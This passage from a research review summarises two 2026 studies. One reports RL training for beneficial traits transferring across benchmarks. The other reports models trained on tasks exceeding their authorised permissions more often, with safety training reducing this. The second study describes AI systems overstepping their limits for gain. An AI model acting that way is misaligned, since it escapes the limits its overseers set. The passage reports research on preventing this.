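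OpenAI reports transfer from a different kind of training, RL on realistic scenarios that target good traits. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found improvements outside the subject areas used in training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*, the traits included truthfulness and concern for human well-being, and these scenarios made up only a small share of the RL data. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, but this count doesn't show how large the improvements were.

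*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) separates new wording from new rules more clearly. Its models carried out tasks in which they could gain by exceeding what they were authorised to do. RL on the tasks alone made such violations more common. Safety training made them less common on 24 new tasks, including when the prompt expressed the same permission in different words. It also helped when the rule changed so that each account had its own limit instead of sharing one overall allowance. The safety-trained model had learned to follow the stated limit, not just to be cautious, since it used extra permission when the prompt granted it and completed nearly as much legitimate work as the model trained only on the tasks.
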